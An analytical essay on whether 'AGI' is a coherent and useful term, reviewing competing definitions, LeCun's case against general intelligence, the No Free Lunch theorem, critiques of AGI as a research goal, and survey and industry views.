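If AGI is like this, we should expect confusion over Astra as AI gets close to AGI, and that confusion doesn't show that AGI was never real. This would also explain why the term used to work. Toner, who describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud", makes a similar point. In the early 2000s, the term distinguished a distant ambition from programs that filtered spam or recognised postcodes, and the details didn't matter for that purpose. She thinks AI has since entered the cloud, and that the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was plainly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

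But I expect the travellers in Palo Alto would conclude that they can keep the name "Bay Area" as long as they start naming towns.

The comparison makes AGI seem better defined than it is, because cities have fixed locations that everyone agrees on. The Charter's standard changes with the economy, and nobody knows how far apart the definitions are. Agüera y Arcas thinks AI met his definition by 2023, while Hassabis expects AI to meet his in five to ten years. If both are right, at least eight years separate the two.

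Recognising AGI on sight, as some people hope to do, has not so far avoided the problem. Toner lists serious claims, made in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, that AGI had arrived, while other serious people still put it a decade or more away. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argues that AGI is not a milestone at all, because people ought to be able to tell when somebody has reached such a momentous one.

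### An attempt to fix the definition

The most direct reply to the charge of vagueness is to offer a testable definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many mental tests and working out statistically which results rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and makes each worth 10% of the AGI score.

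| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
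| Storing long-term memories | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick out the largest number quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability breaks down further. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for working out a rule from examples, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 missed two of the four points for working out rules and the one for adapting.

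The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that GPT-5 had mastered the school subjects but could not form a lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, a model that can process a very large amount of text at once can seem to remember until a job takes days or weeks. OpenAI's context management for Astra may be another example. It clearly helped Astra within a game, but according to Forrester "the learning dies with the run", and the tests of stored memory include questions about the previous day.

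Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, both older than Astra, so guessing Astra's score is risky. But they count the ARC puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already scored seven out of ten. The game results featured so heavily in September's announcements could therefore add at most three points.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) considers the score a major improvement on rankings by a single skill, but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on storing memories would still get nine points for speed, as if speed could make up for being unable to store memories. He also objects that the method tests each system only once.

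The point about weighting seems right to me, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede it. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but then they add the ten scores together. If they used the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), GPT-5 would get zero, because one of its scores is zero. They admit that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, that other weightings could be reasonable, and that people should report the whole profile, not just the total.

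The score also depends more on judgement than its percentages suggest. The paper describes kinds of task rather than supplying a fixed exam, so different people can grade the same system differently. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this approach because companies can train a model on a fixed exam, and fixed exams tend to cover a skill badly. A score of 100% is supposed to represent a well-educated adult, but it requires mastery of everything on the list, so many well-educated adults would presumably score lower.

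A bigger problem is getting others to adopt the definition. Five months later, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, published a rival list of ten faculties. According to Kahn, they compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, and suggest that AGI must at least match the median person on every faculty. This avoids the problem of adding up scores, because a system that scores zero on memory can't qualify. But there are now two careful definitions, with different lists and different groups of people as the standard.

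### Blurred edges or several meanings?

"Bald" is a vague word. People agree that losing hair makes a man balder, and disagree only about where baldness starts. "Bank" is ambiguous, because it can mean either the side of a river or a place to keep money. Choosing a cut-off would make "bald" precise, but it wouldn't clarify "bank", because the speaker has to say which meaning he intends.

The problem with "AGI" is more than a vague boundary, because its definitions can rank the same systems in opposite orders. One system might earn its owner $100 billion a year from routine office work but never learn anything new. Another might pick up any game or trade as quickly as a bright teenager, though nobody has found a way to make money from it. Under the profit definition, the first is AGI and the second is nowhere near it, while under ARC Prize's definition the reverse is true. People who hold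 these definitions disagree even about which system is *closer* to AGI, so they couldn't settle the matter by agreeing on a cut-off.

But "AGI" isn't quite like "bank" either, because most of its meanings come from the same idea, a machine that can do the range of things a human mind can do. They agree about easy cases, and nearly all of them exclude a spam filter. The profit definition is the exception because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being intelligent. Psychologists have another technical meaning for "general intelligence", and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate has mostly gone on without reference to it.

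The main fault of "AGI" is that it has several related meanings, most of which are also vague. Legg told an interviewer in 2025 that AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive things "people can typically do", and Kahn reasonably asks which things and which people. The DeepMind list answers much of his question, but it doesn't bring Legg's meaning closer to that of his co-founder Hassabis, who wants a machine that could have come up with general relativity.

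More precise tests can make "AGI" less vague, but only the speaker can remove the ambiguity, by saying which meaning they intend. People can check, and perhaps refute, the claim that "Astra is AGI by Forrester's criteria of August 2025", but they can't do that with "AGI has arrived". This is a good reason to stop making the bare announcement. Spelling out the criteria also makes the term less useful, since the speaker could then usually delete "AGI" without losing any information.

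## Is there any such thing as general intelligence?

A definition can clear up an ambiguous term only if there is a coherent idea behind the term, and Yann LeCun thinks there is none behind "AGI". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". His reason, which he also gave his Paris audience, is that human intelligence is itself specialised.

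In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out the full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that humans aren't general, that the existing definitions of AGI all fail, and that researchers should adopt a different goal.

### Magnus Carlsen and the chess program

Goldfeder and colleagues describe two reasons people call human intelligence general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving about and reasoning abstractly. The second is that a person can learn almost any trade, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because the standard of generality in each is the range of things humans do, so humans are bound to meet it.

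They offer an evolutionary explanation instead. Natural selection made people good at what kept their ancestors alive in the physical world. Chess feels harder to us than walking but is easier for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. We can't perceive our own blind spots, so we mistake what we can do for the full range of possible tasks.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. Computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun said on the podcast that this is because chess rewards searching through a huge number of possible moves, and people don't have the memory for it.

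But the program that beats him can do only one thing, like the pocket calculator, so the example is about level of skill rather than generality. An athlete who came second in every Olympic event would win no gold medals but would be the most general athlete there.

Echolocation is a better example for the paper's case against general intelligence, because bats do it far better than any person could learn to. But people learn to read, do calculus and write software, and none of these skills helped anyone survive in the Stone Age, so the abilities evolution selected for must also work on tasks very different from the ones they evolved for.

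### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate, which is the standard behind Legg and Hutter's formula. Hassabis conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

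Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither general nor universal in these senses. They doubt that the brain meets Hassabis's theoretical standard, but say it would hardly matter if it did, because in practice people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

They are right that we learn little from the theoretical standard. A cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could run any program, including one that learns, so it would meet the standard too. But solving only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems isn't good evidence of specialization either. A national library holds an infinitesimal fraction of the books someone could type at random, and nobody would call it a specialist library for that reason. Nearly all possible problems are like those random books, with no pattern to learn and no reason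 to want the answer.

A commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that people can learn "anything not everything", which is roughly Hassabis's position. Another commenter points out that LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent", and that most people would call such a machine AGI. LeCun and Hassabis disagree about how soon such machines will arrive and which methods will produce them, but their dispute over generality is largely about what to call such machines.

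### Three criteria for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition has to be *feasible*, meaning that someone could build the thing in principle. It has to be *consistent*, so a definition that claims generality must cover a truly general range of tasks. And it has to be *assessable*, with a clear measure of progress. They find a fault in each of the definitions they examine:

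| Definition | Alleged fault | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mental abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Inconsistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| Pretty much any cognitive task humans can do (Hassabis) | Inconsistent | It covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills (Chollet) | Inconsistent | Chollet himself calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense" |
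| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Inconsistent in one entry, not assessable in another | It covers only paid work, and testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |
| A wide range of tasks at human level or above (Google DeepMind, 2023) | Infeasible | No finite system could perform so much without adapting |
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Infeasible | The range includes every computable environment |

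The Charter's wording appears twice in the paper's table, once under the names of the Google DeepMind researchers, and the two entries give different faults. They don't contradict each other, since the table lists only one fault per entry, but the difference makes the labels look rather arbitrary. The verdict on Google DeepMind's definition is also puzzling, because people have finite brains and already perform a wide range of tasks at human level.

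The charge of inconsistency, which accounts for most of the table, is valid only if "general" means "covering everything", which it usually doesn't. A general store, for example, sells many kinds of goods but not every kind.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the reply that this is mere semantics. They say that words matter when they name a field's goal, and that believing humans to be general has led researchers to the needlessly narrow aim of imitating them. Their argument is a reason to aim beyond human abilities, but it doesn't make the concept of general intelligence incoherent. Generality can also come in degrees, so humans can be very general without being universal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel with five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can do all human cognitive tasks.

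### What the No Free Lunch theorem says

Goldfeder and colleagues base their case that true generality is infeasible on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which they summarise as saying that no single algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert and others published several such theorems in the 1990s, some about learning from examples and some about searching for the best solution. According to these theorems, *if we average over all possible problems and count each one equally*, every algorithm performs equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

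*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. You learn that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and you have to guess what 0 gives. Most people would say 0. But the sixteen numbers you haven't seen could each give any of nineteen results, so 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit what you know. Each possible result for 0 occurs in 19¹⁵ of those rules. If every rule is equally likely, your guess has a one in nineteen chance of being right, whatever method you used.

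Under the theorem's assumption, no system can learn, so the theorem doesn't show that specialists are better than generalists. If the assumption held, even AlphaFold, the protein-folding system that Goldfeder and colleagues cite as a successful specialist, could not have used known proteins to predict the structures of new ones better than by guessing.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating a uniform distribution over problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that the search version holds for a finite set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is "closed under permutation". If each problem is to find the highest point on a map, the set must contain every map that can be made by shuffling the heights among the places on any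 map in it. Walking uphill is a sensible way to start on a real map, because neighbouring places tend to have similar heights, but it would be useless on a randomly shuffled one. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

Real problems do seem to share structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure this structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the same measure that Legg and Hutter's formula uses: the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all data sets in the theorem's uniform average can barely be compressed, while real ones compress well. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays as images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The tables contained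 no spatial patterns, yet the networks found regularities that provably carried over to new data. The researchers also found that language models assign higher probability to simple sequences even before training. They conclude that a flexible learner biased toward simple answers can handle very different kinds of problem. This doesn't show that one system can be the best at all of them, but broad competence doesn't require that.

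A defender of the theorem can ask how anyone knows that the next problem will have structure too. Experience can't settle this, because Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning which problems to expect. Their answer is to give the learner a built-in preference for short programs, where "short" depends on the information the learner already has. The question is a version of David Hume's problem of how we can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. The problem is real, but it applies to a chess program or a protein-folding program as much as to a general system.

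Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument, which doesn't rely on the theorem, is that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. That seems right if the tasks are unrelated, but human tasks overlap, so learning arithmetic helps with both accounting and physics. They accept that shared structure can help, but warn that training on conflicting tasks can also make a system worse at each of them. They cite models that send each query to a specialised part of the network as evidence for specialisation, though each of these models is still one system that does many things for its users.

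Whether a specialised or a general learner does better may depend on how broad the test is. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter helped to write, compares specialised learners with AIXI, an idealised agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. A specialist may do better on a particular set of tests, but as the set gets broader, AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually, provided that both start from the same data. However, neither AIXI nor the formula can be computed, so the guarantee applies to an ideal limit, not to next year's models.

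### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which they define as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human domain. It doesn't need to have all these skills from the start, so they measure it by how quickly it learns new ones. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject his use of the word "general" and his view that human intelligence should be the benchmark.

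The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. This fits the definition of SAI if SAI is a learner that can become different specialists, with one copy training on proteins and another on laundry. But a learner that could become any specialist humans need sounds very much like what Hassabis calls general.

SAI does no better than the definitions of AGI on the paper's own criteria.

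The claim that SAI avoids the No Free Lunch problem by requiring adaptation instead of performance is mistaken, because adapting to a task is learning, and the theorem about learning applies to it directly. SAI instead avoids the problem because it covers only human tasks and useful ones, as do most definitions of AGI. It is more demanding than those definitions in one way, since it must *exceed* humans, at physical tasks as well as mental ones.

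SAI isn't meant to be general, so it can't fail in the way that the definitions of AGI supposedly do. But the paper's two descriptions of it differ. The abstract requires SAI to outperform humans at "anything important that we can do", while the formal definition covers any task, including trivial ones.

**Assessability.** Goldfeder and colleagues do not define importance or utility. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possibilities and say the choice is largely separate from their argument, but their measure depends on it. Suppose one system learns accounting in a day and plumbing in a year, while another learns each in a month. We can't say which adapts faster overall without deciding how much each skill matters. If we weight skills by economic value, we face the same difficulties as with OpenAI's Charter.

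The definition also sets no minimum speed, so a system that learns very slowly could still qualify. It doesn't specify whether to measure speed in hours, examples or computing power. A system might also seem to learn quickly because it had met something similar in training, which Chollet's measure tries to correct for. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a monograph that treats adaptivity as a stage on the way to AGI, instead measures how many of a system's settings humans still have to choose. It acknowledges that this measure is crude and that developers could game it by fixing those settings in advance.

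### The link to world models

Goldfeder and colleagues think that a focus on adaptation favours two technologies. One is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of raw data without human labels. This can supply broad background knowledge, and today's language models already depend on it. The other is a world model, which lets a system try out actions in simulation before taking them. For example, a robot that can predict how a glass will slide can learn to carry one with fewer breakages. They think such a model should predict a compact description of the situation, because the physical world is too detailed and too random to predict pixel by pixel.

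They contrast this with language models that produce one token at a time, whose errors they say "diverge exponentially with prediction length". LeCun gives the chance that a whole answer is right as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 100-step answer would be right about 37% of the time.

The formula assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step and that no error can be repaired. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. If each line had carried even a one-in-100,000 chance of an irreparable error, the chance of finishing without one would have been below 1%. More likely, something in the process was catching mistakes. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that SAI doesn't require a particular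 architecture, so someone could accept their goal and pursue it with language models.

### Responses since February 2026

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* mostly relayed the argument, along with the earlier objection from Hassabis and Musk. Eric Siegel, a former Columbia professor who helps companies use machine learning, called the paper a net positive in a Forbes opinion piece, which Machine Learning Times reprinted as *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. He thought "adaptable" was the best word in the new name because people can measure how quickly a system gets good at a task. But he worried that "superhuman" and "intelligence" would keep the old hype going, and noted that LeCun's start-up had just raised $1 billion.

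Siegel welcomed SAI as a return to narrow AI that tackles one task at a time. But the definition of SAI describes a much more ambitious project, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do.

Google DeepMind has kept the older term "AGI", which Genewein and colleagues use for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They treat intelligence as a continuum and see no need for a very precise threshold. They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest", but this phrase is about as vague as "anything important".

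## Is AGI a bad goal for research?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI is a poor goal for the field however well anyone defines it. Someone can therefore accept that general intelligence is a coherent idea and still agree that researchers shouldn't aim for it. The sixteen authors, who work at universities, non-profit institutes and companies including Google, presented this at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which argues for a view and needn't report an experiment.

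A "north-star goal" is one that guides a whole field. The phrase comes from the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed five levels of AGI in 2023. The goal of AGI dates back at least to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference on AI, about four decades before Gubrud first used the term, so it is hard to blame the term for all of the field's bad habits.

### The six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing their goals well. They argue that talk of AGI makes these problems worse, though AI research already had them.

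They call the first trap the "illusion of consensus". People use the same term and assume that they share a goal. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, IBM writes that a conscious system about as intelligent as an average person would count as AGI, then a few lines later that there is no consensus on the definition. A reader who stopped early would think that AGI involves consciousness, which most technical definitions ignore. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) warns that governments and the biggest technology companies are making important decisions based on what they think AGI will entail. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness handle a similar problem better. They know that some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible and reflect different values, so they argue about the values openly.

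The second trap is bad science. In 2022, researchers presented a model's ability to link particular objects to a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without establishing that this ability had much to do with human imagination. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that researchers present exploratory work as if it confirmed a hypothesis. For example, a team might try twenty changes to a model, find one that raises a score, and write the paper as though they had predicted it. A vague goal makes this easier, because almost any higher score can be presented as progress towards AGI.

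People presume value-neutrality when they treat a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's formula, which looks neutral because it never mentions people, although Legg and Hutter had to decide to count reward and to give simple environments the most weight. Some people, including the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, similarly consider IQ tests snapshots of current cultural values. The charge against the formula is a bit harsh, since the values come in when somebody decides that a high-scoring machine is worth building. A sum over infinitely many environments needs some weighting, and simplicity is a natural choice for a mathematician.

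A "goal lottery" occurs when luck or incentives decide what researchers work on. Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, were neglected for decades while industry favored expert systems, which follow rules written by hand. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations in parallel had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the same forces in the race for top benchmark scores, and they doubt that even Chollet's ARC puzzles do more good than harm once the media and marketing departments take an interest. The Astra launch partly supports their doubt, since OpenAI opened its announcement with the higher of the model's two ARC scores.

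"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the shortcuts in a program that take more work to fix later. A team that calls its model general can put off deciding what the model is for. The paper lists eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including handling many tasks, handling unfamiliar data and accepting many kinds of input, and most papers that rely on the word don't specify which meaning applies. This vagueness causes problems in broad benchmarks, many of which are bundles of separate small tests that may not match anything users need.

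The last trap is exclusion. Image-recognition software from several large companies mistook Black people for gorillas. The press reported the problem in 2015, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say it was still occurring more than eight years later. They blame such failures on leaving the affected communities out of the design. AI researchers also leave out other disciplines, as when they announce, without asking doctors, that a model can replace them, or make claims about intelligence without reading the psychologists who study it. Few universities can afford the computing power the largest models need, so companies have the most say over the field's goals.

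### Systems with no operating conditions

The idea of generality debt builds on an older objection. In 2024 Timnit Gebru, founder of the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on how AGI became a dominant goal, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of futurist movements that includes transhumanism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They also make an engineering objection, which someone can accept without accepting the history.

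Engineers test a product under its standard operating conditions. The maker of a lift states its maximum load, and inspectors test it with that load. Software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays can also have stated conditions, such as scanner type, patient age and image quality, and a hospital can measure its error rate under them. But if a company advertises a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", testers can't tell which conditions to test or when they have tested enough. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose and scope, according to a summary of their paper in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025).

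People can still test a general system one use at a time. For example, a hospital could try a general model on its own X-rays and approve it for that job only. This would protect the hospital's patients, but not someone at home who asks the same model about a rash or about mixing two medicines. A company that sells one model to everybody will never be able to test every use. The objection therefore shows that general systems are harder to certify than specialised ones, not that nobody should build them. It also applies to the chatbots already on sale, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

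### Which traps would survive without the word?

Laboratories could drop the word "AGI" and keep their plans, or they could give up the plans as well. Here is a rough judgement of what each change would do:

| Trap | If laboratories dropped only the word | If they dropped the goal too |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | It would ease, unless the new word were just as vague | It would ease |
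| Bad science | It would mostly survive, since "imagination" needs no help from "AGI" | It would ease slightly, but researchers overclaim about narrow systems too |
| Presumed value-neutrality | It would survive, because "intelligence" carries the values | It would partly survive, since choosing any task involves values |
| Goal lottery | It would survive | It would survive, perhaps with a different winner |
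| Generality debt | It would survive, since the systems would be as general as before | It would mostly disappear if each new system had a stated purpose |
| Exclusion | It would mostly survive | It would ease where smaller systems needed less computing power |

The term "AGI" contributes most to the first trap. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and "strong AI" cause similar disagreements, so a substitute could easily recreate the trap. Two of their examples also have little to do with AGI. The neglect of neural networks began long before the term existed, and software that labels photographs is very narrow AI.

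One can also reject the goal but keep the word. Keep The Future Human, an essay against building AGI, uses the term freely. It recommends building "tool AI" instead of AGI, arguing that tool AI could provide almost everything people want.

Nobody has measured how much the term "AGI" aggravates problems such as exaggerated claims. That would require comparing papers that invoke AGI with otherwise similar papers that don't, and counting the exaggerated claims in each group. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, describes a partial precedent for avoiding the term. Before deep learning took off, many machine-learning researchers avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed that their work was rigorous statistics. Earlier over-promising had led to several "winters",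 in which AI lost support, and researchers had learned not to speculate about the future.

So a field can become more careful around the time it drops a word, although the AI winters probably caused both changes. Dropping the word also had a drawback. AAAI adds that philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over the speculation, and that the academic field's dislike of it divided people worried about present harms from people worried about future ones.

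### Three recommendations, and the case for a better definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations.

- **Specific goals.** Researchers should say exactly what they are trying to achieve. "Halve the number of tumours this program misses in patients under 40" is a goal that outsiders can check and argue with.
- **Many goals.** The field should pursue many worthwhile aims by many methods, and divide its computing power more evenly among them. A single goal might be necessary in some cases, such as a collective response to the climate crisis, but they don't think researchers should assume that it is.
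- **Wider participation.** Users, experts from other fields, people affected by the results and the workers who label training data should all help to choose the goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues then consider the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* similarly treats agreement on the concept as the first step towards measuring it. The position paper's best example of such a definition is Google DeepMind's scheme of levels, which resembles the official levels of automation for self-driving cars. Society could attach particular risks to each level, which would make the values behind the standard visible. The researchers concede that they can't rule out such an effort succeeding, but they give three reasons to prefer their own position.

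Critics say that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This is an argument against making AGI the field's single goal, but not against letting some laboratories pursue it alongside other projects. A single goal also doesn't require a single method. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, wants researchers to integrate different approaches instead of "just making models bigger", according to IBM's *Beyond big models*.

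The argument about hype is better. However carefully researchers define AGI, the words "intelligence" and "generality" seem to have something for everyone, and interested parties can read a utopia or a catastrophe into them. Huang's and Brockman's announcements since 2025 support this, because neither man used any of the careful definitions already in print.

Finally, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that people who pursue AGI lose sight of what the technology is for. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". Part of the problem with this goal is that it is hard to disagree with. OpenAI's mission is already to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", so it could adopt the new goal without changing anything. Their answer is that researchers already know how to test whether a product helps its patients or customers, and that the public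 should deliberate on what counts as a benefit. But if the tests and public deliberation guide research, the overall goal adds little.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

The AAAI surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

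On AGI as a goal, 77% gave priority to "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% to "the direct pursuit of AGI", according to van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives three more results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Pause research until safety mechanisms are in place? | 70% opposed |
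| Public control of AGI that private companies develop? | 82% in favour |
| Will scaling up existing approaches produce AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |

The 77% is weaker support for Blili-Hamelin and colleagues than it looks, because the two options aren't really alternatives. Somebody who wants to build AGI can also want its benefits to justify its risks, and would probably hesitate to choose the option that leaves out the risks. The result shows that most respondents wouldn't put AGI above everything else, but not that they consider it a bad goal. In fact, 70% opposed a pause, which suggests that many were content for the work to continue. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes that majority a little differently, as people who either opposed a halt or thought that nobody could enforce one.

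Each percentage may also be based on far fewer than 475 people. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and AAAI reports that slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body. People interested in a topic were presumably more likely to choose it.

### The case for a shared, distant goal

Many defenders of AGI as a goal think AI research has split into too many specialities. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that included participants at two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. It describes these participants as committed to the view that the field should return from "technical details" to general intelligence. The vast majority of them did technical work themselves.

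Pursuing AGI as a research goal makes sense if the parts of intelligence depend on one another. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers the agent, something that perceives and acts, to be AI's central technical concept, and he sees reasoning, planning and learning as serving action. He counts thermostats as agents, so his view isn't in itself an argument for AGI. But if he is right, researchers could perfect a planner and a memory separately and then find that the two don't work together. Aiming for general intelligence also exposes missing abilities, as the ten-part score by Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-5's memory.

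A shared goal can also give researchers a common standard. In 2012, a group that included Goertzel and Joscha Bach wanted "a common framework for collaboration and comparison of results", and described its requirements as only a convenient starting point for discussion. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such frameworks start out neutral and end up favouring some values over others. That's probably true, but a framework that favours some values can still help two teams compare their results, as long as both know what it leaves out.

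Other researchers want to build AGI to understand the human mind. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes the aim as holding up a mirror to our own intelligence. This is a good reason for some people to work on AGI, but not for the field to devote most of its computing power to it.

The argument from pluralism would have supported AGI research in 2006, when the topic was so unfashionable that researchers hid their projects. If most of the money now goes to AGI, a pluralist should want to spread it more widely but still leave some for AGI.

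Both sides can cite AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, in their favour. According to The Decoder, the AAAI report cites it as an example of how much a specialised system can do for science. Yet it came from DeepMind, whose founders set out to build AGI. That ambition may well have attracted the people and the money, but the team needed a much more specific goal to judge whether a predicted protein structure was correct.

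## Who benefits from the term, and who benefits from dropping it?

If the ambition to build AGI attracted money to DeepMind, the term has commercial value. Critics of the industry have long accused companies of exploiting it. Some of those companies have since begun to disown the term, and other critics accuse them of doing so for their own advantage too.

### "The argument to end all other arguments"

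The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think the term "AGI" helps its promoters avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow make everyone rich. They begin with a promise from the Japanese investor Masayoshi Son, who said AGI was "coming very, very soon" when he joined Donald Trump and Sam Altman on 21 January 2025 to announce Stargate, a huge investment in AI data centres.

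Hanna and Bender argue that people who believe in AGI think a program that predicts words can do science or fill gaps in social services. They say believers also neglect present problems, because wages and public services seem less important if a superintelligence will soon provide everything. Altman, for example, has suggested giving everyone a share of access to AGI, which he calls "universal basic compute". Hanna and Bender also say that promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had just passed.

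The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, made a similar case the same day in its report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). One chapter, *The AGI Mythology*, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has answered objections to data centres' emissions by saying that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway, so it is better to build the data centres and let AI solve it. Anyone can justify almost any harm this way, because the promised benefit has no stated size or date. According to the institute, people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the fix would work.

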